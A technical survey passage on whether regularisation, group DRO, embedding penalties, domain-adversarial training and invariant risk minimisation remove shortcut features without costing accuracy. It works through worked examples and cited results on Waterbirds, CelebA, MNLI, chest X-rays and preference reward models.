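Regularisation adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with some property of the model, usually the size of its weights. Training then minimises

$$\text{loss} + \lambda\, R(\beta),$$

where $\beta$ is the list of weights, $R$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Developers mainly use regularisation against overfitting, but many hope that it will also shrink the weight on a shortcut. Bombari and Mondelli's regression showed one way this can go wrong, since a moderate ridge penalty made the model rely on a cue that it would otherwise have ignored. A penalty can also shrink the weights on core features, because the size of a weight doesn't reveal which kind of feature it belongs to.

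Some penalties act on a model's confidence or on differences between environments, but these four act directly on the weights:

| Penalty | $R(\beta)$ | Extra knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| L1 (lasso) | $\sum_i \lvert\beta_i\rvert$ | None |
| L2 (ridge) | $\sum_i \beta_i^2$ | None |
| EYE (expert yielded estimates) | $\lVert\beta_r\rVert_1 + \sqrt{\lVert\beta_r\rVert_1^2 + \lVert\beta_k\rVert_2^2}$ | A list of features known to matter |
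| Causal effect | $\sum_i \beta_i^2 / \lvert e_i\rvert$ | An estimate $e_i$ of each feature's effect on the label |

In the EYE formula, $\beta_k$ holds the weights on the known features and $\beta_r$ holds the weights on the other features. The symbol $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2^2$ is the sum of squares. Weight decay, a standard setting in neural-network training, works much like L2 regularisation.

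### Two features that always agree

Suppose a core feature and a shortcut have the same value in every training example, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the target is twice that value. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the data perfectly. The sum of squares is smallest when both weights are 1, so a weak L2 penalty splits the work equally. A stronger one shrinks both weights to $2/(2+\lambda)$:

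| $\lambda$ | Weight on each feature | Squared error while the features agree | Squared error once the shortcut is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 3.13 |

The penalty cuts the shortcut's weight by three quarters, but it cuts the core feature's weight just as much, so the model gets worse on both kinds of test data.

L1 gives every split into two non-negative weights the same penalty, so a small difference in scale determines which feature the model uses. If the shortcut's values are 10% larger, a weight of 1.82 on the shortcut has the same effect as a weight of 2 on the core feature, and the model with the smallest penalty uses the shortcut alone. If the core feature has the larger values, the shortcut gets zero weight. L1 can therefore give the best or the worst result, depending on the units of measurement.

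*Learning Credible Models* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2017) introduced the EYE penalty for medical risk models, where doctors already know some of the risk factors. If a known risk factor always has the same value as another feature, and their weights must add up to 2, the penalty is 2 with all the weight on the known factor and 4 with all of it on the other, so EYE selects the known factor. It can't distinguish a shortcut from a core feature that nobody has listed, because it treats both as unknown.

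*Causal Effect Regularization* (Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma, 2023) proposes a regulariser that tries to make that distinction using each feature's estimated causal effect. A feature's causal effect is how much the label would change, on average, if only that feature changed. For a shortcut, this is zero. In the two-feature example, a weak penalty divides the weight in proportion to the estimated effects, so estimates of 1 and 0.001 leave the shortcut with a weight of only 0.002.

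The estimates are least reliable when the shortcut is most strongly correlated with the label. In one test, Kumar and colleagues classified the sentiment of tweets, with the author's race as a spurious feature whose expected effect was zero. Their two estimators gave 0.01 and 0.02 when race and sentiment were unrelated, but 0.31 and 0.37 when the two matched in 99% of cases. In the two-feature example, an estimate of 0.37 would leave the shortcut with a weight of 0.54. Kumar and colleagues prove that ranking the effects correctly, up to a constant factor, can be enough, but their proof fixes the overall size of the weights and allows the penalty to be as strong as necessary.

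### When the developer knows only some core features

In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) compared all four penalties in a more realistic setting. One network converts each input into known concepts, which are core features that people have named, such as a bird's beak. A second, pretrained network extracts further features. Some of these are unknown concepts, which also affect the label, and others are shortcuts, but the developer can't tell them apart. A linear model then predicts the label from both sets of features. L1 and L2 penalise only the weights on the second network's features.

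According to their Proposition 1, L1 and EYE may increase the weight on a shortcut, but L2 and causal-effect penalties never do. The proposition also implies that L2 shrinks the weights on unknown concepts along with the weight on the shortcut.

The guarantee for L2 is too strong, as one of the paper's own synthetic datasets shows. Its output depends on two unknown concepts with weights of 1 and 2, and its shortcut combines both of them into a single number. Once the inputs are standardised, these three sets of weights give the same predictions on the training data:

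| Weights on concept 1, concept 2 and shortcut | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 0 (the true weights) | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.51, 1.02, 1.12 | 2.65 | 2.56 |
| 0, 0, 2.29 | 2.29 | 5.25 |

The L1 penalty is lowest when the model uses only the shortcut, and the L2 penalty is lowest when the shortcut contributes about half of the prediction. In the experiment, L1 likewise moved all the weight to the shortcut, and L2 spread it over all three features. L1, L2 and EYE all made the model more dependent on the shortcut than it was without regularisation. The proof shows only that certain combinations of weights shrink, so a single weight can still grow.

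Proposition 2 gives conditions under which a penalty removes a shortcut completely. It covers one known concept, one unknown concept and a shortcut equal to $\delta_c$ times the known concept plus $\delta_u$ times the unknown one. If both coefficients are positive, L1 succeeds when $\delta_c + \delta_u \le 1$. Above 1, using the shortcut gives a smaller L1 penalty, because a weight of 1 on the shortcut replaces a total weight of $\delta_c + \delta_u$ on the concepts. If both concepts raise the output, L2 can succeed only when the shortcut rises with one concept and falls with the other. The causal-effect penalty succeeds when the shortcut's estimated effect is close enough to zero.

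Hong and colleagues advise standardising all features, arguing that this makes $\delta_c + \delta_u$ equal 1. That is generally true only if the two concepts are perfectly correlated. If they are uncorrelated, values of 0.6 and 0.8 give a standardised shortcut, but their sum is 1.4, so L1 would keep the shortcut.

### Synthetic and real data

All the penalties worked when the shortcut depended only on known concepts. L1 and L2 leave those concepts unpenalised, so the model could get the same information from them without a penalty. But in a small neural network, the penalties failed even in this easy case. When the shortcut was the output plus random noise, only the causal-effect penalty worked. Hong and colleagues had set the shortcut's effect to 0.001 by hand, so this result depends on the developer already knowing which feature is the shortcut.

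They also varied how strongly the shortcut correlated with an unknown concept. In the test data, the shortcut was random. The mean squared errors there were:

| Correlation | No penalty | L1 | L2 | EYE | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 1.02 | 2.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 5.89 | 0.00 |

L1 did much better here than one might expect from Proposition 1, while L2 and EYE soon became worse than no penalty. Every model had a training error of 0.00003 or less, so a developer who checked only their fit to the original data would have seen no difference between them.

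Hong and colleagues ran experiments on three sources of real data. They scored two classification tasks, from Colored MNIST and MNLI, by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. In their version of Colored MNIST, colour matched the label perfectly in training and was reversed in the test set. Increasing the penalty strength from 0.001 to 0.1 raised the AUC by nearly 0.9. The known concepts came from a network trained on digits with random colours, and they suggest that these concepts were probably enough to identify the digit class.

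The MNLI experiment used only entailments and contradictions. Negation words appeared with contradictions in the training set and with entailments in the test set. Penalty strengths above 0.01 reduced the weight on this shortcut but also made predictions worse. All the penalties except the causal-effect one pushed the weights on unknown concepts towards zero, even though the known concepts alone were not sufficient for the task.

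This is good evidence that the penalties removed core signal. The shortcut was misleading in the test set, so a model that only stopped using it should have improved. None of these test sets preserves the training correlation, so the result doesn't measure in-distribution accuracy. A model that has lost core signal would probably do worse on in-distribution data too, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

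The third source was MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records, and the task was to predict how long patients stay in intensive care. Hong and colleagues built ten shortcuts from the length of stay itself and found them hard to remove. They also classified 12 of the 19 real variables as known concepts only because each had a correlation above 0.1 with the length of stay. A spurious feature could also meet that criterion, so this experiment provides little evidence about the value of expert knowledge.

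### Why group DRO needs strong regularisation

A strong penalty can be useful when the training objective also protects the worst group, as in group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO):

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$. The algorithm gives each group an importance $q_g$. At each step it multiplies a group's importance by $\exp(\eta L_g)$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and rescales the importances so that they add up to 1. It then updates the network in proportion to $q_g$, so groups with a high loss count for more.

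Sagawa and colleagues found that this can fail in large networks. Once a network fits every training example, the loss is close to zero in all groups, and there is no worst group left to improve. They therefore made a perfect fit impossible, either by stopping training early or by raising the L2 coefficient from its default of 0.0001 to 0.1 on CelebA and 1 on Waterbirds. Each cell gives average accuracy and then worst-group accuracy on test data:

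| Dataset | Regularisation | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Default | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% |
| | Strong L2 | 95.7% / 21.3% | 96.6% / 84.6% |
| | Early stopping | 93.8% / 6.7% | 93.2% / 86.0% |
| CelebA | Default | 94.8% / 41.1% | 94.7% / 41.1% |
| | Strong L2 | 95.8% / 37.8% | 93.5% / 86.7% |
| | Early stopping | 94.6% / 25.0% | 91.8% / 88.3% |
| MNLI | Default | 82.5% / 65.7% | 82.0% / 66.4% |
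| | Early stopping | 82.8% / 66.0% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Under standard training, strong L2 regularisation left the shortcut in place and stopped the network from fitting many of the exceptions to it. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3% on the test data and from 100% to 35.7% on the training data. When a network can no longer fit every example, it lowers its average loss most by misclassifying the few birds that are exceptions to the shortcut. On CelebA, the same penalty raised average accuracy by one percentage point and lowered worst-group accuracy by three.

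With group DRO, the network still fits those examples. Under strong L2, it classified 97.5% of the worst group's training examples correctly on Waterbirds, and most of that accuracy carried over to new images. Compared with standard training at default settings, average accuracy fell by 0.7 points on Waterbirds and 1.3 on CelebA, while worst-group accuracy rose by 24.6 and 45.6 points. Stronger L2 didn't help BERT on MNLI, but early stopping raised worst-group accuracy by 12 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.1. These averages measure in-distribution accuracy directly, unlike the results of Hong and colleagues.

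Small groups still generalised less well, so Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a tuned constant. On Waterbirds with strong L2, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by 1.1 points and lowered average accuracy by 0.1 points.

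### Later evidence on group DRO

Zhai, Dan and colleagues explained mathematically why regularisation matters in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022). They studied regression with squared loss in linear models that have more features than training examples. Each training step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, and only one combination of those inputs fits every target exactly. Giving some examples more importance therefore changes the path training takes but not the solution it reaches. If the weights start at zero, that solution is the minimum-norm solution from Khani and Liang's analysis.

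Zhai and colleagues extended the result to very wide neural networks. They also proved that regularisation must be strong enough to lower training performance significantly, or the model will still end up close to the one from standard training. Real networks don't follow the theory exactly, since group DRO had 17 points higher worst-group accuracy than standard training on Waterbirds even at default settings.

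Careful tuning accounts for part of group DRO's advantage over standard training. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tuned weight decay, stopping time and other settings for every method, using worst-group accuracy on a validation set. Standard training then reached worst-group accuracies of 85.5% on Waterbirds, 79.7% on CelebA and 67.6% on MNLI, compared with 87.1%, 86.9% and 78.0% for group DRO. When Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 14.9 points across four datasets. So a developer needs group labels for validation as well as for training.

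More recent results are mixed. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that group DRO did not improve the worst group on FMoW, a set of satellite images, even after extensive tuning. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applied group DRO to already trained classifiers. This improved accuracy averaged over groups on most datasets, but the initial losses were often so low that the weights hardly changed. On one synthetic image set, group DRO corrected about half the errors in the minority groups but lowered accuracy in the majority groups.

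Regularisation still matters in language models much larger than BERT. *STaR-DRO* (2026) tested a new variant of group DRO on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Raising weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the validation loss in all nine groups and narrowed the differences between them, so there was no trade-off between groups, at least in loss.

### Penalties on the embedding

Newer methods penalise the embedding, the network's representation just before final classification. *Elastic Representation* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines two penalties on it. The nuclear norm works like L1 and limits the number of independent features. The Frobenius norm works like L2 and makes the network more likely to keep correlated core features together.

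In a linear simulation by Wen and colleagues, an L1 penalty alone set 68% of the weights on spurious features to zero, but also 49% of those on core features. Adding an L2 penalty lowered these figures to 56% and 35%. In-distribution error still fell from 29.3 without a penalty to 3.3 with L1 and 3.2 with both, because the unpenalised model had badly overfitted. A penalty can therefore improve in-distribution accuracy even if it discards many core features, provided there is enough overfitting to remove.

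The method needs no group labels. On CelebA, it raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.5% and worst-group accuracy from 45.0% to 52.6%, compared with standard training. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, adding it to group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 69.4% to 70.5% but lowered average accuracy from 89.6% to 79.0%. Wen and colleagues took the baseline figures from earlier papers, so differences in tuning may explain part of that drop. Even so, the drop is hard to reconcile with their claim that the method sacrifices very little overall performance. Their theorem gives an upper limit on in-distribution error in linear regression. The limit shrinks as data grows, but this doesn't rule out a loss on a dataset of a given size.

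Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, use group labels to locate the shortcut in the embedding. Their method, SCER, averages the embeddings within each group. The difference between waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water gives a spurious direction, and the difference between waterbirds and landbirds on the same background gives a core direction. Let $A_{\text{spur}}$ and $A_{\text{core}}$ measure how much the final classifier relies on each direction. Training minimises

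$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{worst group}} + \lambda_{\text{spur}} A_{\text{spur}} - \lambda_{\text{core}} A_{\text{core}}.$$

So the objective explicitly rewards core signal, which a plain L1 or L2 penalty can't do. In a simplified setting, Park and colleagues show that the worst group's error is usually $\Phi\big(\tfrac12 (A_{\text{spur}} - A_{\text{core}})\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Reducing reliance on the shortcut therefore doesn't help if reliance on core features falls by the same amount.

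Their results, again as average and then worst-group accuracy, were:

| Dataset | Standard training | Group DRO | SCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.1% / 69.1% | 88.8% / 78.6% | 92.1% / 91.2% |
| CelebA | 95.1% / 62.6% | 91.4% / 89.0% | 92.7% / 91.4% |
| CivilComments | 85.4% / 63.7% | 81.8% / 70.6% | 81.7% / 74.0% |
| MNLI | 80.9% / 66.8% | 81.1% / 76.0% | 80.4% / 76.8% |

SCER lowered average accuracy by 2.4 points on CelebA, 3.7 on CivilComments and 0.5 on MNLI compared with standard training. On Waterbirds, the 84.1% for standard training looks like an unweighted average over the test images, so SCER's apparent gain there is probably not an in-distribution gain.

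SCER's lead over group DRO also depends on how well group DRO has been tuned. In Sagawa and colleagues' most thorough search, group DRO reached worst-group accuracies of 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MNLI, so SCER is clearly ahead only on CelebA. SCER's extra penalty helps more when exceptions to the shortcut are very rare. On Colored MNIST with a 99% correlation between colour and label, SCER reached a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%, compared with 38.7% for group DRO. When one group was missing from the training data, SCER reached 59.6% and group DRO 44.1%.

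## Can a model be trained to ignore differences between domains without losing accuracy?

The origin of the data can sometimes be used to distinguish a shortcut from a core feature, which a penalty on weights can't do. A metal token that appears on one hospital's X-rays and not on another's is unlikely to be a sign of pneumonia. Several training methods use this by penalising a model for relying on whatever varies between domains, such as hospitals, cameras or websites. This can cause almost no loss of accuracy when the domains differ only in irrelevant ways. When they also differ in how common each label is, a model that removes all information about the domain must make errors.

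Models often lose accuracy when applied to a new domain. *Clinical AI in Radiology*, a review article, cites an analysis of 83 radiology studies in which almost half of the externally tested models had at least a moderate drop in accuracy, and nearly a quarter had a major one.

### Domain-adversarial training

Domain adaptation means training a model on one domain, the source, so that it works on another, the target. In the hardest version, the developer has labels only for the source, for example labelled film reviews and unlabelled book reviews. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, use a network with three parts: an encoder, a label head and a domain head. Each training step works as follows:

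1. The encoder converts a batch of source and target examples into representations.
2. The label head predicts the labels of the source examples, with loss $L_y$.
3. The domain head predicts which domain each example came from, with loss $L_d$.
4. Each head changes its own weights to lower its own loss.
5. The encoder changes its weights to lower $L_y$ and raise $L_d$.

With $\theta$ for the encoder's weights and $\mu$ for the step size, the fifth step is

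$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta}\right).$$

The minus sign before $\lambda$ comes from a gradient reversal layer, which *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced. The layer sits between the encoder and the domain head. It passes the representation on unchanged and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ during backpropagation. The domain head can be removed after training.

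Adversarial training can also target a known cue, such as a patient's sex, if the adversarial head predicts the cue instead of the domain. When the domains are hospitals, developers don't have to identify the cue, because any feature that reveals the hospital raises the penalty. This includes core features such as signs of severe disease, which help the domain head predict the hospital if one hospital sees more advanced cases.

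The theoretical case for hiding the domain is a bound by Ben-David and colleagues. Leaving out the terms for limited data, it is

$$\text{target error} \le \text{source error} + \text{distance between domains} + \lambda^*,$$

where $\lambda^*$ is the lowest total error that any single classifier can achieve on the two domains. Developers can estimate the distance by training a classifier to tell the domains apart. If its error rate is $\epsilon$, the estimate is $2(1-2\epsilon)$, which is 1.8 for an error rate of 5% and zero for guessing. Adversarial training lowers the first two terms, but $\lambda^*$ depends on the target labels, which the training procedure never sees. The encoder can therefore raise it without anyone noticing.

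### When hospitals have different disease rates

Suppose 10% of patients at hospital A have a disease and 50% at hospital B, and the encoder hides the hospital perfectly. The representations then have the same distribution at both hospitals, so any classifier that uses them flags the same share of patients at both. At least one of those shares must be wrong:

| Share flagged at both hospitals | Minimum error at A | Minimum error at B | Average |
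|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| 30% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% | 0% | 20% |

In general, if a model's features must have the same distribution at two hospitals, its error rates at the two hospitals add up to at least the difference between their disease rates. This holds even if the X-rays show the disease perfectly and a model without the constraint would make no errors. If the developer trains and tests on both hospitals, these errors are a loss of in-distribution accuracy, which occurs because removing the hospital cue damages the core features.

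Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a more general bound, which also covers encoders that hide the domain only partly. Let $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ be the distributions of the labels at the two hospitals, and $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ those of the representations. If the labels differ at least as much as the representations do, the errors satisfy

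$$\varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_B \ge \tfrac12\big(d_{JS}(Y_A, Y_B) - d_{JS}(Z_A, Z_B)\big)^2.$$

The Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$ is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. To calculate it for the labels, take the entropy of the average disease rate, subtract the average of the two entropies, and take the square root. For rates of 10% and 50% that is

$$\sqrt{0.881 - \tfrac12(0.469 + 1)} = \sqrt{0.147} \approx 0.383.$$

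If the representations hide the domain perfectly, the bound is half of 0.147, or about 7 percentage points. If they still differ by 0.2, it falls to 1.7 points. The counting argument gives a loss of 40 points in the perfectly hidden case, so the bound greatly understates the loss here. Zhao and colleagues note that their bound isn't always the tightest.

Disease rates can differ between real datasets. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists them for six collections of chest X-rays. Pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, appears in 20.0% of the images from Boston and 38.6% of those from Stanford. A model that removed every difference between these two collections from its representation of the images would have an average error of at least 9.3% in detecting effusion, with both collections weighted equally.

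Müller and Berens cite a more extreme case, a widely used COVID-19 dataset in which almost all the positive X-rays came from one source and the negative ones from other hospitals. Hiding the source from a model would hide nearly all information about the diagnosis. Disease rates differ between hospitals, which makes the hospital a useful shortcut but also means that hiding it lowers accuracy.

One remedy is to match representations separately for each label. These conditional methods match healthy patients at hospital A to healthy patients at hospital B, and sick patients to sick patients, whereas plain matching compares all patients at once. The disease rates can then differ between hospitals without causing a penalty. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) uses this approach and calls plain matching "fundamentally flawed" when label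 shares differ. However, conditional matching needs labels, or good estimates of them, in both domains. It also penalises core features if the cases within a label differ between domains, for instance if the sick patients at one hospital are sicker.

### Equal label shares are not enough

Zhao and colleagues also give an example in which both domains have the same share of each label and hiding which domain an input came from still fails. The source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5. A single rule that gives label 1 to everything between −0.5 and 1.5 classifies both domains perfectly.

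If the encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both domains fill the range from 0 to 1, and the domain head can do no better than chance. But inputs with label 1 are now above 0.5 in the source and below 0.5 in the target, so any prediction that is right for one domain is wrong for the other, and a model with no source errors gets every target example wrong. $\lambda^*$ has risen from 0 to 1, while the lower bound is zero because both domains have the same label shares.

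*Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (2021) derives a different lower bound that doesn't depend on label shares. It also concludes that, without labelled target data, adversarial training may produce a representation in which the two domains need conflicting rules.

Plain domain-adversarial training gives little protection against a cue that is equally common in every domain but whose relation to the label changes. In Colored MNIST, for example, red and green are about equally common in both training sets and in the test set, so the domain head could do little better than chance if the representation contained only the colour. A classifier using that representation would be right on 85% of the training images but only 10% of the test images.

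Zhao and colleagues trained domain-adversarial networks on four pairings of the digit datasets MNIST, USPS and SVHN. Accuracy on the target digits peaked within ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source digits kept rising. They attribute the decline to differences in how often each digit appears in the datasets, though conflicting rules like those in their example could produce the same pattern. Either way, a developer without target labels can't detect the peak and so doesn't know when to stop training.

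### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks at how features relate to the label, not at how common they are. It needs labelled data from several environments, and it searches for a representation $\Phi$ on which one and the same final classifier is the best choice in every environment. Finding such a representation exactly is a hard optimisation problem, so *Invariant Risk Minimization* proposes a practical version, IRMv1. It minimises

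$$\sum_e \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\lVert \nabla_{w}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi)\big|_{w=1} \big\rVert^2 \Big],$$

where $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$ and $\Phi$ now outputs the prediction itself. The number $w$ rescales that output, making the model more or less confident. If rescaling would lower the loss in some environment, the gradient there is not zero and the model pays a penalty.

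On Colored MNIST, colour is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% of the time in the other. A model that uses only colour, with a confidence of 85%, is therefore overconfident in the first and underconfident in the second. Its gradients in the two environments are about 0.087 and −0.087, so its penalty, the sum of their squares, is about 0.015. A model that uses only shape, with a confidence of 75%, has no penalty, because shape is right 75% of the time in both environments.

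The shape model does have a higher ordinary loss, 1.125 against 0.845 for the two environments together. The penalty outweighs this difference of 0.28 only if $\lambda$ is above about 19. A model that mixes both cues has a lower loss than either, so in practice $\lambda$ has to be larger still. IRM compares with the earlier results as follows:

| Model | Training environments | Reversed colours |
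|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Standard training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM lost 16.6 points of accuracy on the training distribution and gained 49.8 on the shifted one. The grey model lost 13.9 points on the training distribution, so ignoring colour accounts for that much of IRM's loss. The other 2.7 points were lost because IRM had to find the cue itself. A developer who already knows that colour is the shortcut would do better to remove colour from the images.

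Minimising the loss in the worst environment, as group DRO does for groups, is not a substitute for IRM. *Invariant Risk Minimization* gives the example of a cause $X_1$, a target $Y$ equal to $X_1$ plus noise, and an effect $X_2$ equal to $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. If the noise in $Y$ has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, the best regression gives $X_2$ a weight of 0.91 in the first and 0.95 in the second. Minimising the worst-case loss is equivalent to training on some weighted mixture of the two environments, so the model still relies almost entirely on $X_2$. Only the regression on $X_1$ alone has the same weight in both environments.

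However, the guarantees for IRM are weak. *Invariant Risk Minimization* proves them only for linear models, and the number of environments they require grows with the number of features. With 100 features and a representation of rank 10, the theorem requires about 100 environments, although two were enough on Colored MNIST.

Later work found that invariant risk minimization (IRM) can fail even in simple cases. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and varied how reliable they were. For some settings, the simplified form of IRM behind IRMv1 found a worse predictor than standard training did. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied the published IRM code to another coloured version of MNIST, with two colours per label. IRM did no better than standard training under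 either of two ways of dividing the data into environments, while a model trained on greyscale images worked perfectly.

### A benchmark on medical images

Müller and Berens used three image datasets to test methods that hide a known cue. In the chest X-ray task, the label is pleural effusion and the cue is the patient's sex. In the retinal scan task, the label is drusen (deposits under the retina) and the cue is an artificial filter. The third task uses handwritten digits, with stroke thickness as the cue. The cue and the label matched in 95% of the training images.

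Some of the methods split the representation into one part for the label and one for the cue, then penalise statistical dependence between the two. Distance correlation measures that dependence directly, and MINE estimates it with an extra network. Rebalancing repeats images from the rare groups. The table gives AUC in percent on each dataset's original test set and on an inverted one, where the cue and the label match in 5% of cases. The last column shows how accurately a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the part of the representation used for diagnosis; guessing would give 50%.

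| Method | Chest, original | Chest, inverted | Retina, original | Retina, inverted | Sex readable (chest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 79 | 46 | 99 | 74 | 85 |
| Rebalancing | 88 | 84 | 99 | 90 | 67 |
| Adversarial | 83 | 64 | 99 | 93 | 69 |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 85 | 72 | 99 | 92 | 61 |
| Distance correlation | 79 | 49 | 99 | 88 | 76 |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 88 | 85 | 99 | 98 | 54 |
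| MINE | 88 | 85 | 98 | 97 | 52 |

None of the methods in the table substantially reduced performance on the original test sets, and most raised the AUC for chest X-rays. But those sets don't have the training data's 95% correlation, and the benchmark doesn't measure performance on data that does. On such data, a rule that used only the patient's recorded sex would have an AUC of 95%, higher than the 88% that the best methods reached on the original chest test set. The methods therefore probably reduce performance on data like the training data.

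The counting argument helps explain why distance correlation needed rebalancing on the chest X-rays. In the training data, 95% of one sex and 5% of the other have an effusion, so a diagnosis completely independent of sex can be right at most 55% of the time. Rebalancing equalises the two rates, which removes this limit. Without rebalancing, adversarial training also got worse on the chest X-rays once the correlation passed 90%. MINE, however, did well without rebalancing. It can't have reached complete independence on the training data and still diagnosed so accurately, so its success probably depends on an imperfect penalty. It was also slow, taking 52 minutes on the chest X-rays compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

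Another method, maximum mean discrepancy, lowered the AUC on the original chest test set to 74%. Müller and Berens suggest that the method is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler explanation is that their formula compares the distributions of the two parts, so two identical copies would get a perfect score despite being completely dependent.

On the chest X-rays, hiding the cue more thoroughly barely improved accuracy. With rebalancing alone, the patient's sex could still be predicted 67% of the time, but accuracy was within a point of the methods that reduced this to nearly 50%. On the inverted retinal scans, though, distance correlation with rebalancing scored 8 points higher than rebalancing alone.

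### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Yang and colleagues tested correction methods on data from hospitals not used in training. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, covering four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes and six algorithms, including group DRO and plain and conditional adversarial training. The adversarial methods were meant to remove information about age, sex or race, not about the hospital. The main outcome was the fairness gap, the difference between two demographic groups in the rate of harmful errors, such as missed disease.

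On Boston test data, the rate at which models with standard training missed an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Group DRO and adversarial training could close this gap while keeping AUC similar. Yang and colleagues describe the AUC losses across tasks as minimal, but AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. On the "no finding" task, fairer models had lower average precision and F1 scores, which depend on how many of the flagged cases are correct, and their calibration differed more between groups.

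Models with a high AUC in Boston also tended to have a high AUC on five external datasets, but fairness often didn't transfer. In 5 of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in 3 more the relationship was only weakly positive. An early workshop version, *On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-ray Classification under Distribution Shift*, raised the question of whether removing such shortcuts is beneficial at all.

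In the journal version, adversarial training had the smallest fairness gap of the six algorithms, averaged over 42 external comparisons. Choosing the model whose representation revealed least about the patients' demographics also worked better than choosing the one that was fairest in Boston. These comparisons include only models whose AUC in Boston was within 5% of the best standard model's, so they show that some useful corrections reduce AUC only modestly, but not how much a typical attempt reduces it.

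### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers train the language model to earn high scores. Reward models learn from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has chosen the better one. If the chosen answers are usually longer or more flattering, the reward model can learn to reward length or flattery. In the standard loss, the probability that answer $w$ is chosen over answer $l$ is $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

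Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, apply the idea of invariance to this problem. A score shouldn't change when only the length or tone of an answer changes. Their method, PRISM, minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_w - r_l - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \rho_j^2.$$

$K$ is close to 1 when the two answers have similar shortcut features and close to 0 when they differ, so training requires a slightly larger margin on pairs where the shortcut can't help. The number $\rho_j$ is the correlation between the scores and shortcut feature $j$ within a batch. Since $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1, the first change increases the influence of an undecided pair by at most 5%, and the correlation penalty probably has a larger effect.

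Simple rules measure length and vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates features such as sycophancy. The features also include helpfulness, which a reward model is supposed to measure, so penalising the correlation between helpfulness and the reward score could remove signal the model needs.

Ye and colleagues tested PRISM on two benchmarks that differ from the training data. On RewardBench, they compared it with a standard reward model that also uses Llama-3 8B:

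| RewardBench category | Standard loss | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4% | 98.7% |
| Chat Hard | 65.1% | 68.3% |
| Safety | 87.8% | 91.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.4% | 93.1% |
| Average | 84.7% | 87.8% |

They report no accuracy on held-out pairs from the training mixture, so any loss of in-distribution accuracy is unknown. The small drop on ordinary chat is compatible with such a loss.

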